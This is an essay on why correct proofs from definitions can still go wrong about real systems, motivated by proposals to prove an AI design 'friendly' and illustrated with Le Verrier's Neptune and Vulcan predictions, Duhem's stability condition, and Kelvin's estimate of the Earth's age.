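# Rigorous but wrong: when proofs from stated definitions can be trusted about the real world

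## What a proof from definitions establishes, and what it leaves open

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and some researchers who shared the idea hoped to define "friendly" mathematically and then prove, before anyone switched a machine on, that its design met the definition. A correct proof would show that the design, as written down, has the defined property. It would leave open whether the machine matches the design, and whether that property is what people had in mind when they asked for a friendly machine. Astronomers, geologists and programmers face the same problem whenever they reason from definitions and assumptions to a claim about something real, and some of them have reached false conclusions using correct mathematics.

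### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is valid but not sound: every toaster is a gold object, every gold object is a time machine, and so every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid because no argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" can have true premises and a false conclusion. Checking the form takes no knowledge of toasters, so a computer can do it, but for the same reason the check gives no information about toasters.

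An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw in a proof that a bridge will stand does not show that the bridge will fall.

Every derivation starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof within the system. A proof in pure mathematics may need nothing else. An argument about a real thing also needs general laws and a model, a simplified mathematical description of the real system. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, uses the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Before calculating anything, an astronomer has to choose Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity as the law, and then decide which other planets to include in the model, whether to ignore the asteroid's inner structure, and what positions, velocities and masses to use.

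Ord and colleagues call an argument about a risk "sound" if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. A theory or model is adequate if it can predict the relevant features to the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for a great many purposes, but not for electron orbitals. They ask only for adequacy because the logician's definition of soundness requires true premises. Newton's theory is, strictly speaking, false, so that definition would rule out every argument that relies on it, including most of those in engineering.

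### What a definition can do

A stipulative definition is a decision to use a word in a certain way. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) introduces the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. But this gives us no reason to think that any raimexes exist, or that any particular creature is one.

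A descriptive definition also has to fit the way people already use the word, so counterexamples count against it. How closely it must fit depends on its purpose. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, but somebody else could have held the office first. The definition therefore fits every actual case and fails in some possible ones. This is a problem for anyone defining "harm" for a new kind of machine, because a definition might cover every harm in the historical record and still miss one that no person or machine has yet caused.

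Most formal work on everyday concepts does something in between, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described this as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists his four requirements for the replacement: similarity to the original, exactness, fruitfulness (it should figure in many general laws or theorems) and, when those are met, simplicity. Similarity can give way to the other requirements. Whales once counted as fish in ordinary speech, but biologists excluded them because a concept of fish without whales was more useful to them. Similarly, Pluto stopped counting as a planet in 2006, though Pluto itself hadn't changed, because the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" to require, among other things, that a body has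 cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

So an explication is never simply correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, compares choosing an explication to choosing a language. An explication can still be good or bad for a purpose. The usual example of a good one comes from set theory. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which it matters which member comes first, but sets have no order. They therefore define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody ever meant by "pair". Mathematicians don't mind, because the definition gives them the one property they wanted, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members are identical and their second members are too.

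Mathematicians could state in one line what they wanted from a definition of ordered pairs, which helped enormously. Nobody can yet do that for friendliness. Peter Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that nothing is lost if they vanish along with it. His reply clearly works for ordered pairs, but Strawson's objection has more force for "harm", because people who are afraid of being harmed have a problem that did not come from loose wording, and a theorem about a similar concept does not solve it.

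### Socrates and the hemlock

*The Parable of Hemlock* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates what goes wrong when a definition is used in place of evidence. Socrates is about to drink hemlock, and an onlooker wonders whether it will kill such a good man. A student of philosophy scornfully replies that all men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man, so it is logically certain that he will die. Socrates drinks the hemlock, and nothing happens. The student then concludes that it is logically certain that Socrates is not a man.

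Both inferences are valid, but neither helps predict what the hemlock will do. If mortality is part of the definition of "human", then fluent Greek, red blood and even human DNA do not establish that Socrates is human, and an observer has to see him die to find out. In a later post, *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky replaced the word with its definition, which shows that the second premise already contains the conclusion: all mortal featherless bipeds are mortal; Socrates is a mortal featherless biped; therefore Socrates is mortal.

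Redefining "human" moves the risk of error from one premise to the other without changing its size. Let O stand for what people can observe about Socrates beforehand, such as speech, clothing and red blood, and let M stand for dying after a cup of hemlock. If we define "human" by O alone, we can be sure that Socrates is human, but "all humans die of hemlock" is then an empirical generalisation, and the chance that it holds for Socrates is P(M|O), the probability of M given O. If we define "human" as O and M together, we can be sure of the generalisation, but the chance that Socrates is human is also P(M|O). To estimate that chance, we have to observe what hemlock does. Yudkowsky's more careful reasoner has seen thirty people drink it and all thirty fall over. If that were the only evidence, a standard rule of thumb due to Laplace would put the chance that the next drinker falls over at 31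 in 32.

Anyone who defines "friendly" faces the same choice. If the word means "never harms people", then friendly machines are harmless by definition, but someone still has to establish whether a particular machine is friendly. If it means "runs a program that satisfies formula F", mathematicians may be able to prove that the machine's program does so, but that proof leaves open whether such machines harm people.

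One commenter on the parable pointed out that nobody competent thinks validity alone can support an empirical claim, and that Aristotle probably defined the human being as a rational animal, with nothing about mortality in the definition. Another disputed Yudkowsky's claim that, because a syllogism is valid in every possible world, observing its validity can never be evidence about this one. The commenter answered that finding a valid argument *from premises one already believes* is evidence for its conclusion, provided one's beliefs have some correlation with reality. That seems right, and proofs are worth doing because people do not see everything that follows from what they accept. In Yudkowsky's own example, the rules of arithmetic settle whether 29384209 is a prime number, but nobody knows the answer without doing the work. A derivation extends the premises' support to a conclusion that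 may surprise everyone, but it adds no support of its own.

### Tying a word to a measurement

Albert Einstein made the same distinction for geometry in *Geometry and Experience* (1921), an address to the Prussian Academy of Sciences that January. He asked how mathematics, a product of thought, could fit real objects so well. He answered that mathematical statements are uncertain when people use them to describe real things, and that the ones we can be sure of describe nothing real.

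Einstein's example was the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. On the old view, everyone knows what a straight line is, and the axiom states a self-evident truth about it. On the modern view, "point" and "straight line" have only the meaning that the axioms give them, which is why the theorems are certain and also why they have no bearing on physical objects. To apply geometry to the world, Einstein added the proposition that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways that Euclid's geometry allows for bodies in three dimensions. This makes geometry a branch of physics, so it can be wrong. Einstein thought that Euclidean geometry was wrong on a rotating disc. Moving rods contract along their direction of motion, so more of them fit around the rim than Euclid's ratio of circumference to diameter allows. Einstein credited this view of geometry with making the general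 theory of relativity possible.

In *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1957), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote that mathematics defines concepts by means of other concepts, but physics must also attach some concepts to particular real things. He called the first of these links "coordinative definitions". *Conventionalism in geometry*, a 2015 course handout on Reichenbach, gives the standard example of defining one metre as the length of a certain rod in Paris. Metrologists have since changed the standard, but under that definition nobody could discover that the rod was really 99 centimetres long, because "metre" had no other meaning.

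Reichenbach used a thought experiment to show that physics cannot do without such decisions. People live on a flat plane beneath a glass surface with a large hump in it. Light from above casts shadows of everything on the glass onto the plane, and a force distorts every object on the plane to match the corresponding shadow. The people measure their plane and conclude that it has a hump. If the force were heat, they could detect it, because copper and wooden rods would expand differently and give different geometries. But if the force acts on all materials alike and nothing can screen it off, no measurement will reveal it. Whether the plane is "really" flat then has no answer until somebody decides what counts as equal length in two different places.

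Facts still limit the choice of a coordinative definition, because they determine whether it is useful. Defining length by a transported rod works only if two rods that match in one place still match after they are moved to another. As evidence for the corresponding assumption about clocks, Einstein pointed out that atoms of the same element emit light at the same sharp frequencies wherever they have been. If the rods had stopped matching, physicists would have had good reason to drop the definition, even though it would not have been false. "Friendly" has no agreed measurement of this kind, nor any record of two measurements agreeing.

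But real rods bend and expand, so measurements test geometry only together with the physics of rods. Henri Poincaré had pressed this point, and Einstein accepted it in principle. In Reichenbach's version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)*, physics, coordinative definitions and geometry are tested together against observation. A failed prediction shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not which part.

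Eisenthal and Patton (2022), in *Reichenbach's empirical axiomatization of relativity*, argue that Reichenbach belonged to an older tradition in which physicists base their axioms on empirical facts from the start, rather than inventing a formal system and then looking for something it describes. They place the physicist Heinrich Hertz in the same tradition. When Hertz set out mechanics in axioms in 1894, it had already been successful for two centuries and needed tidying. He even allowed that some logical vagueness had perhaps been wise while the science was young. A formal definition of friendliness would have to be written before there was comparable experience to draw on.

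### Five places where a derivation can fail

Between the first definition and the working machine there are five places where an argument about a real system can break.

1. A step can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results had flaws, most of them from rounding and transcription.
2. A law can be false. Physicists once calculated with caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, and there is no such fluid.
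3. The model can omit something. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.
4. The definition can miss the concept. Suppose an engineer defines a safe lift as one whose doors never open between floors. A lift that shuts its passengers in and never opens its doors again is safe by that definition.
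5. The artefact can differ from its description. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of control software used imperial units where the software that received its output expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues sort errors into calculation, theory and model, which covers the first three places. They count the lost spacecraft as a calculation error, but that kind of error is worth keeping separate for someone who has proved a theorem about a design, because rechecking the theorem would not find it. A computer that checks every line of a proof is very good at catching wrong steps, but it does not catch errors in the other four places.

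The lift example differs from the others because its argument may have no false premise. A false law or a missing isotope makes an argument unsound, so in principle an expert could find the error by checking each premise. The argument about the lift can be sound, and the lift can be built exactly to the drawings, while the passengers are still stuck. To find the problem, someone has to compare the definition with what people wanted from it, and often the only way to do that is to ride in the lift.

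### The chance that the argument is unsound

All this would be easier to live with if people discounted proofs accordingly. Ord and colleagues give a formula for doing so. Let X be the failure that everyone is worried about and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term covers the case in which the argument holds, and the second the case in which it doesn't. The formula is elementary probability theory. Ord and colleagues add that a safety report can supply only P(X|A), while the public wants to know P(X). An argument in a safety report that a disaster is impossible establishes only that P(X|A) is zero, and there may still be a real risk.

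Take a machine whose designers have proved that its chance of failure is at most one in a million. Allow a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, counting a definition that misses the concept as one of the ways to be unsound, and suppose that in that case the machine fails 10% of the time. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand, a thousand times the proved figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the designers spent another year improving the proved bound to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand. If they spent the year halving the doubt about the argument, they would halve the risk.

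An error rate of 1% looks reasonable for published science, perhaps even too low. Ord and colleagues report an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe how physicists argued, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work at Brookhaven, that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than two in a billion. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. No one would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Max Tegmark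 and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk, so the flaw did no harm in this case.

That good outcome bears on the 10%, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what it should be. It depends on everything known about the machine apart from the proof. If the machine had a long record of running without trouble, someone might put the number at one in a thousand, and the total would fall to about one in 90,000.

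A second argument also helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, both will be unsound only once in 10,000 times, and with the 10% unchanged, the total is again about one in 90,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Two proofs about a machine may use different methods and still share a definition of "failure". If half of the original 1% was doubt about that definition, the second proof doesn't reduce that half, and the total is still about one in 2,000.

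Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, correction raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. The remaining 10% chance that their reasoning is right still brings the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Finding numbers to put into the formula is harder. For the reliability of theories, models and calculations, they say that often the best anyone can do is set bounds from the historical record.

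## Neptune and Vulcan: the same calculation right once and wrong once

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice inferred an unseen planet from the motion of a known one. An observer in Berlin found the first, Neptune, in 1846, on the night he started looking. The second, Vulcan, does not exist. Le Verrier used Newton's laws and much the same mathematics both times, and his error about Vulcan did not come from a mistake in the algebra.

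### The trouble with Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Other astronomers had already recorded it 17 times, mistaking it for a star, so there were positions going back to 1690. No single orbit fitted them all, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. The gap between the calculated and observed positions grew towards 1800, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830, and by the 1840s was larger than ever.

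*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović 2016) reviews the explanations proposed for Uranus's irregular motion. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observations, but new observations soon stopped fitting his tables as well. A comet might have struck Uranus around 1781, but a single impact could not explain why the orbit kept changing. Neither a resisting medium nor a massive moon fit the data. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law, so he pursued the second.

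Astronomers usually start from a planet's mass and orbit and work out its effect on its neighbours. Le Verrier had to work backwards from the effect on Uranus. The unknown planet's direction was easy to find. Uranus moves faster than any planet further out, so an outer planet pulls it forward as it approaches and back after it has passed. The pull changed direction in 1822, when Uranus passed the planet, so the planet lay in the same direction as Uranus that year.

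Neptune's mass and distance were much harder to determine, because a planet twice as heavy pulls equally hard from 1.4 times as far away. Astronomers also didn't know what path Uranus would have followed without Neptune's pull. A slightly different eccentricity, which measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, can produce some of the same effects as another planet's pull. In a modern treatment that Krajnović describes, the problem has seven unknowns, four of which describe Uranus's undisturbed orbit.

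To get started, Le Verrier borrowed a distance from the Titius–Bode rule, which puts the planets at

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

astronomical units from the Sun. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and n goes up by one for each step outwards from Venus, where it is 0. The rule gives 19.6 for Uranus, close to the true 19.2, and between 38 and 39 for the next planet. It had no theory behind it. Le Verrier then adjusted the orbit of his imaginary planet to make the leftover errors in Uranus's position as small as possible. On 1 June 1846 he published a direction with an uncertainty of about 10 degrees, and he refined it on 31 August.

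He also wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, who got the letter on 23 September. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, first looked for an object with a visible disc but found none. D'Arrest then suggested using a new star chart. Galle read out star positions while d'Arrest checked them off, and just after midnight they came to a star that was not on the chart. By the next night it had moved. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), a study of Le Verrier's papers, gives its longitude as 327°24′, which is 52 arcminutes, or a little under one degree, from Le Verrier's prediction of 326°32′.

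### Peirce's "happy accident"

The rest of the prediction was poor. John Couch Adams, a young mathematician in Cambridge, had done a similar calculation without publishing it, and his figures were no better. Krajnović compares both sets with the modern values:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Orbital period (years) | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
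| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |

Le Verrier predicted a planet 20% farther away than Neptune and more than twice as heavy. Astronomers soon discovered these errors. Sears Cook Walker, at the US Naval Observatory, realised that the French astronomer Lalande had recorded Neptune as a doubtful star in May 1795. With half a century of motion to work from, Walker calculated a nearly circular orbit with a period of 166 years.

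Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, concluded that Neptune was not the planet in Le Verrier's calculations and that Galle's discovery was a "happy accident". According to Physics Today's *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*, Peirce was one of several ambitious Americans who saw the affair as a chance to raise the standing of US science. But he also had a real argument, based on orbital periods. Uranus takes 84 years to go round the Sun, so a planet with a period of 217 years would complete about two orbits for every five of Uranus's. A ratio so close to whole numbers should have peculiar effects on Uranus that Le Verrier had not taken into account. Neptune completes about one orbit for every two of Uranus's, so its effects are different.

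Peirce himself answered half the question. He calculated Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton and found that a planet of that mass on Walker's orbit did account for the motion of Uranus, including the awkward observation of 1690. So the planet Galle had found was the one disturbing Uranus.

Such a bad orbit could point in the right direction because it ran close to Neptune's real one in the years around the discovery. André Danjon showed in 1946 that both Le Verrier's and Adams's orbits had to do this to reproduce Uranus's observed motion. The high eccentricity made it possible. On average, a planet on Le Verrier's orbit would cover 1.66 degrees a year, against Neptune's 2.18. But planets move faster when they are nearer the Sun, and in 1846 Le Verrier's would have been about 33 AU from it and moving at roughly 2 degrees a year. The error in the orbit's shape largely made up for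 the error in its size, but only for a few decades. In 2011 Neptune returned to where Galle had found it, and by then Le Verrier's planet would have completed only about three-quarters of a circuit.

Luck still played some part. Adams's various predictions ranged over more than 20 degrees, and an error of one degree is much smaller than Le Verrier's own estimate of his uncertainty. But Galle didn't need a prediction that accurate. James Challis had been searching from Cambridge since July, in an area centred on Le Verrier's June position, and he recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August. He missed it because he stopped comparing the two nights at star number 39, and Neptune was number 49. A fairly rough direction was enough for an astronomer to record the planet, and the calculation could reliably supply one. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) treats the mismatch between the predicted and real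 Neptune as the "gold standard" for predictions of this kind.

### Mercury and a planet that was not there

After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier went back to studying Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point closest to the Sun moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but about 43 arcseconds a century is unexplained, or one degree in about 8,400 years.

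In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned as he had before and proposed that an unseen planet, or perhaps a belt of smaller bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. That year a French amateur, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing such a planet, and the newspapers called it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and more sightings were claimed, but none was confirmed. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced he had detected a second planet.

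Einstein accounted for the leftover motion in November 1915, using the general theory of relativity. In his theory an ellipse turns, on each orbit, through an extra angle of

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein had nothing to adjust, because astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons. Le Verrier, on the other hand, could choose a mass and distance for Vulcan to suit the answer he needed.

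In Ord and colleagues' terms, Newton's law was adequate for Uranus, where the model left out a planet, but not for Mercury, where the list of planets was complete. Einstein's formula gives only about 0.002 arcseconds a century for Uranus, far too little to explain the discrepancies of 50 to 100 arcseconds that led to Neptune. In both cases, astronomers saw a known planet slightly out of place, and Le Verrier could not look up whether the law or the list of planets was at fault.

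### Duhem's condition

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem proposed a test that would have helped. If a thermometer accurate to 0.2 degrees reads 10°C, the true temperature could be 9.99, 10.01 or any of infinitely many other values, but a calculation has to start from exact numbers. A physicist should therefore ask what the calculation would give for every possible value. Unless the results are too close together for the instruments to tell apart, the deduction makes no prediction and is useless to a physicist, even if it is correct.

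It is not enough to prove that a second statement follows exactly from a first. According to Duhem, quoted in *The Principle of Stability* (Fletcher, 2020), the physicist also needs to prove that the second "remains approximately exact when the first is only approximately true". A derivation that meets this condition is called stable. Stability can depend on the instruments, so a deduction that was useless with one thermometer may become useful with a better one.

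Duhem worried mainly about imprecise data. Fletcher applies the condition to every idealised part of a model, including its laws, and on that reading the argument for Neptune passes and the one for Vulcan fails. Newton's law makes gravity fall off with distance raised to the power 2. If the power were 2.00000016, Mercury's ellipse would turn by the extra 43 arcseconds a century without another planet. The American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested this in 1894. He was wrong about gravity, but his suggestion showed that the argument for Vulcan depended on the power being 2 to the seventh decimal place. The same change would turn the orbit of Uranus by a tenth of an arcsecond in 84 years. To explain the motion of Uranus without Neptune, the power would have had to differ from 2 by hundreds of times as much.

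Someone could have made this check in 1859. Newton had shown in the *Principia* how to calculate how much a nearly circular orbit turns from the power of distance in the law of gravity. The check would have shown astronomers that a tiny error in the law explained Mercury's orbit just as well as Vulcan did, though it would not have ruled Vulcan out.

### Hadamard's geodesics

Better instruments can often make an unstable deduction usable, but Duhem thought that some deductions would never be usable. In a section heading in the French original, *La théorie physique. Son objet, sa structure* (Duhem, 2007 edition), he describes one example as forever unusable. He took it from work that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard published in 1898.

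A particle slides without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretched out to infinity. The surface curves like a saddle at every point, and the particle follows a geodesic, the straightest path the surface allows. Some geodesics loop around the horns and ears forever without going far away. Others wind around for a while and then run off along a horn to infinity. Given the exact starting point and direction, Hadamard could calculate which kind of path the particle would follow.

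Real measurements give only a small patch for the starting point and a narrow range of directions. On a saddle-shaped surface, geodesics that start close together spread apart. Suppose each trip around a horn multiplies the distance between two paths by ten. Then measuring the start ten times more accurately lets a physicist follow the particle for only one more trip. But the question was about all future time, so the number of trips has no limit. If a particle stays near the head forever from one start, every patch around that start, however small, also contains starts from which it escapes, so only a perfect measurement could justify predicting that it will stay.

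Whether the planets will stay in bounded orbits forever under Newton's laws is a famous question, and Duhem suspected it might be of this kind. He thought it was meaningful for mathematicians, but that astronomers might never be able to use an answer.

The equations are still useful, as Fletcher explains. By a standard that grew out of Hadamard's later work, the particle's motion is well behaved, because each start gives exactly one path, and that path varies continuously with the start. For any fixed stretch of time, a physicist can get any desired accuracy at the end by measuring the start well enough. But no imperfect measurement can guarantee that accuracy for all time. The same is true of much simpler systems. If the speeds of two falling particles differ by a millimetre per second at the start, the particles will be 3.6 metres further apart after an hour and, if they could fall for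 a year, about 32 kilometres. So a derivation is stable only for a particular conclusion and over a particular range. Galle could use Le Verrier's orbit to point a telescope that month, but the orbit would have been useless for that purpose a few generations later.

### Schwartz on precise arguments

The mathematician Jacob Schwartz made Duhem's point more bluntly in "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science", a 1960 congress talk published in 1962 and reprinted in Hersh's *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics* (2006). Schwartz wrote that physicists are right to dread precise argument, because an argument that convinces only if it is precise "loses all its force" when its assumptions change slightly, while a looser one may well survive the change.

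In Schwartz's example, a mathematician works hard to solve Schrödinger's equation exactly for the hydrogen atom, and the physicist then mentions four or five small terms that the equation leaves out. The equation approximates a better one, which is itself an approximation. Physicists learn to expect missing terms, so they don't rely on fine details of the solution. Schwartz complained that mathematicians turn a physicist's convenient assumptions into axioms, take them literally, and may persuade the physicist to do the same.

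Sometimes this led mathematicians to reject useful ideas. Physicists had long worked with the Dirac delta function, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of one. Mathematicians correctly pointed out that no function can have that property, and for decades they treated it as an amusing example of physicists' naivety. Then they realised that it was a different kind of object, a generalised function, and that the physicists' calculations had been fine. The proof that no such function exists depended on a definition of "function" that the physicists did not need.

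Schwartz's best example is Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which many people thought explained why a gas settles to a steady pressure. The theorem says that, for suitable systems, the long-run average of a quantity such as pressure is the same for almost every starting state. The exceptions form a set of zero volume in the space of possible states. To conclude that nobody will observe an exception, a physicist has to assume that a set of zero volume has zero probability. But by a standard result, this assumption implies that sets of very small volume have very small probability. Direct calculation in simple cases shows that the pressure is far from its steady value only in a very small volume of states. That already explains the observation, so the theorem is not needed. The explanation depends on the assumption about probability, which people generally did not state. Schwartz admitted that a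 textbook he had co-written had promoted the theorem's importance.

A reader commenting on Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019) objected that the fault lies with people who forget their assumptions, not with mathematics. The objection is partly right. Le Verrier's calculation was extremely precise, and Galle could not have used a vague one. Making an argument sloppier doesn't make it stable, either. Duhem's remedy was more mathematics to track how errors pass from premises to conclusions, and he expected some of it to be beyond the algebra of his day. Schwartz put more trust in the physicist's sense of which details matter. That sense comes from long experience of a subject, and nobody has experience with a kind of machine that hasn't been built.

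### How astronomers could find out

Le Verrier's terms had fixed links to measurement, which Reichenbach called coordinative definitions. "Longitude" meant the same thing in Paris as in Berlin, and Galle could measure it without sharing Le Verrier's beliefs about gravity. Astronomers could also check several independent quantities. Britain's Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had noticed in 1838 that Uranus's distance from the Sun, as well as its direction, differed from predictions. In June 1846 he asked Le Verrier whether the new planet explained the error in distance too. Le Verrier answered at once, and Airy was so impressed that he set Challis searching. Airy had asked Adams the same question the previous November and got no reply.

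Vulcan was harder to refute than Neptune was to confirm. It would have been faint and close to the Sun, so bad luck or poor viewing conditions could explain a failed search. Anyone who gave up on a single planet could still appeal to Le Verrier's belt of smaller bodies. Astronomers tolerated the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years, until Einstein had a better law of gravity and used the discrepancy to test it.

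## Kelvin's age of the Earth: exact mathematics on a wrong model

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin thirty years later, calculated that the Earth had solidified about 98 million years ago. The modern figure for its age is about 4.5 billion years. Unlike Le Verrier, who looked for Vulcan because he trusted a very slightly wrong law of gravity, Kelvin used a correct law of heat conduction. His arithmetic was also right and his measurements were good enough, but he wrongly assumed that nothing moves inside the Earth.

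### The calculation

Kelvin was arguing against British geologists who explained the landscape by ordinary erosion and volcanoes, acting for as long as necessary. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) quotes his account of asking one of them, Andrew Ramsay, whether geological history might have run for ten billion years, to which Ramsay said yes. Kelvin thought thermodynamics ruled this out. Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth, and unless something replaces that heat, the Earth must be cooling.

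In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin's calculation starts with a solid ball of rock, at its melting temperature throughout, whose surface suddenly cools to about its present temperature and stays there. After that, heat can escape only by conduction, passing from hotter rock to cooler rock while the rock itself does not move. England and colleagues compare this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. At first only the skin is cold, and the temperature rises steeply just beneath it. As the cooling spreads inward, the rise becomes gentler. Someone who found the turkey could measure the temperature gradient near the surface and work out how long it had been in the freezer.

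The depth of the cooled layer grows with the square root of time, so if the outer centimetre of turkey takes five minutes to cool, the outer two centimetres take twenty. For a large body that starts at a single temperature, the gradient at the surface is the same as if the whole temperature difference T were spread evenly over a depth of √(πkt). Here t is the time since cooling began and k is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature changes spread through a material. So the gradient is

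G = T / √(πkt),

and solving for the time gives

t = T² / (πkG²).

Kelvin took T to be 7,000°F, or about 3,900°C. His value for k, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s in modern units, came from underground temperatures near Edinburgh. For G he used a rough average of 1°F for every 50 feet, or about 36°C per kilometre. T/G is then about 108,000 metres. Squaring that and dividing by πk gives 3.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 100 million years.

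Kelvin was careful about some of his simplifications. The formula treats the ground as flat, for example, so he checked that even after a billion years the cooling would not be noticeable below 568 miles, which is shallow enough to ignore the Earth's curvature. He gave a wide range for the age, 20 million to 400 million years, because measured temperature gradients ran from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree Fahrenheit per foot and nobody knew how well very hot rock conducts heat. Even the top of that range is only about one-eleventh of the Earth's actual age.

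### Errors in the numbers

A 10% error in T changes the age by about 21%, because the age depends on T² and 1.1² is 1.21, while a 10% error in k changes it by about 10%. So the result is stable, in Duhem's sense, under errors in these numbers. To get 4.5 billion years by changing T alone, Kelvin would have needed rock that started at about 26,000°C. England and colleagues repeat his calculation with the best modern values and get between 24 and 96 million years.

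Better measurements moved Kelvin's estimate further from the Earth's true age. He had deliberately picked a high melting temperature to avoid underestimating the age. By 1893 the American experimenter Carl Barus had found that diabase, a typical basalt, melts between 1,100 and 1,170°C. That is about a third of the temperature Kelvin had used, and it reduces the age to about a tenth of his estimate, or just under 10 million years. The geologist Clarence King took into account that pressure raises the melting point, and arrived at 24 million years. In an 1895 letter to *Nature*, which Scientific American reprinted as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin reported that his own improved calculation gave an age close to King's.

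Like the safety reports that Ord and colleagues discuss, Kelvin's range covered only the uncertainty that would remain if his model was right.

### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineering professor who had once worked as Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published in *Nature* the following year. Perry wrote that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he examined the assumptions instead.

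Besides the conservation of energy, England and colleagues count three assumptions in Kelvin's model. The Earth is rigid, its properties are the same throughout, and it has no undiscovered source of energy. In the model, the temperature gradient near the surface falls because the cooled outer layer keeps getting thicker. Perry saw that the layer would stop thickening if heat travelled more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. Convection could do this, as hot material rises and cold material sinks. England and colleagues compare such an Earth to a bottle of hot cider instead of a turkey, because only the glass is solid and the contents churn.

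In a rough calculation, Kelvin's own numbers give a much greater age if a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a well-stirred interior. The gradient across the lid starts at 3,900/50, or 78°C per kilometre, and can fall only as fast as the whole interior cools. The interior temperature falls by a factor of about 2.7 in a time of RL/3k, where R is the Earth's radius and L is the lid's thickness. This time is 2.8 billion years, so the gradient reaches the observed 36°C per kilometre after about 2.2 billion years. That is 22 times Kelvin's estimate, with the same T, k and G. With modern values for the rock, England and colleagues find that Perry's model allows ages of up to 2 or 3 billion years.

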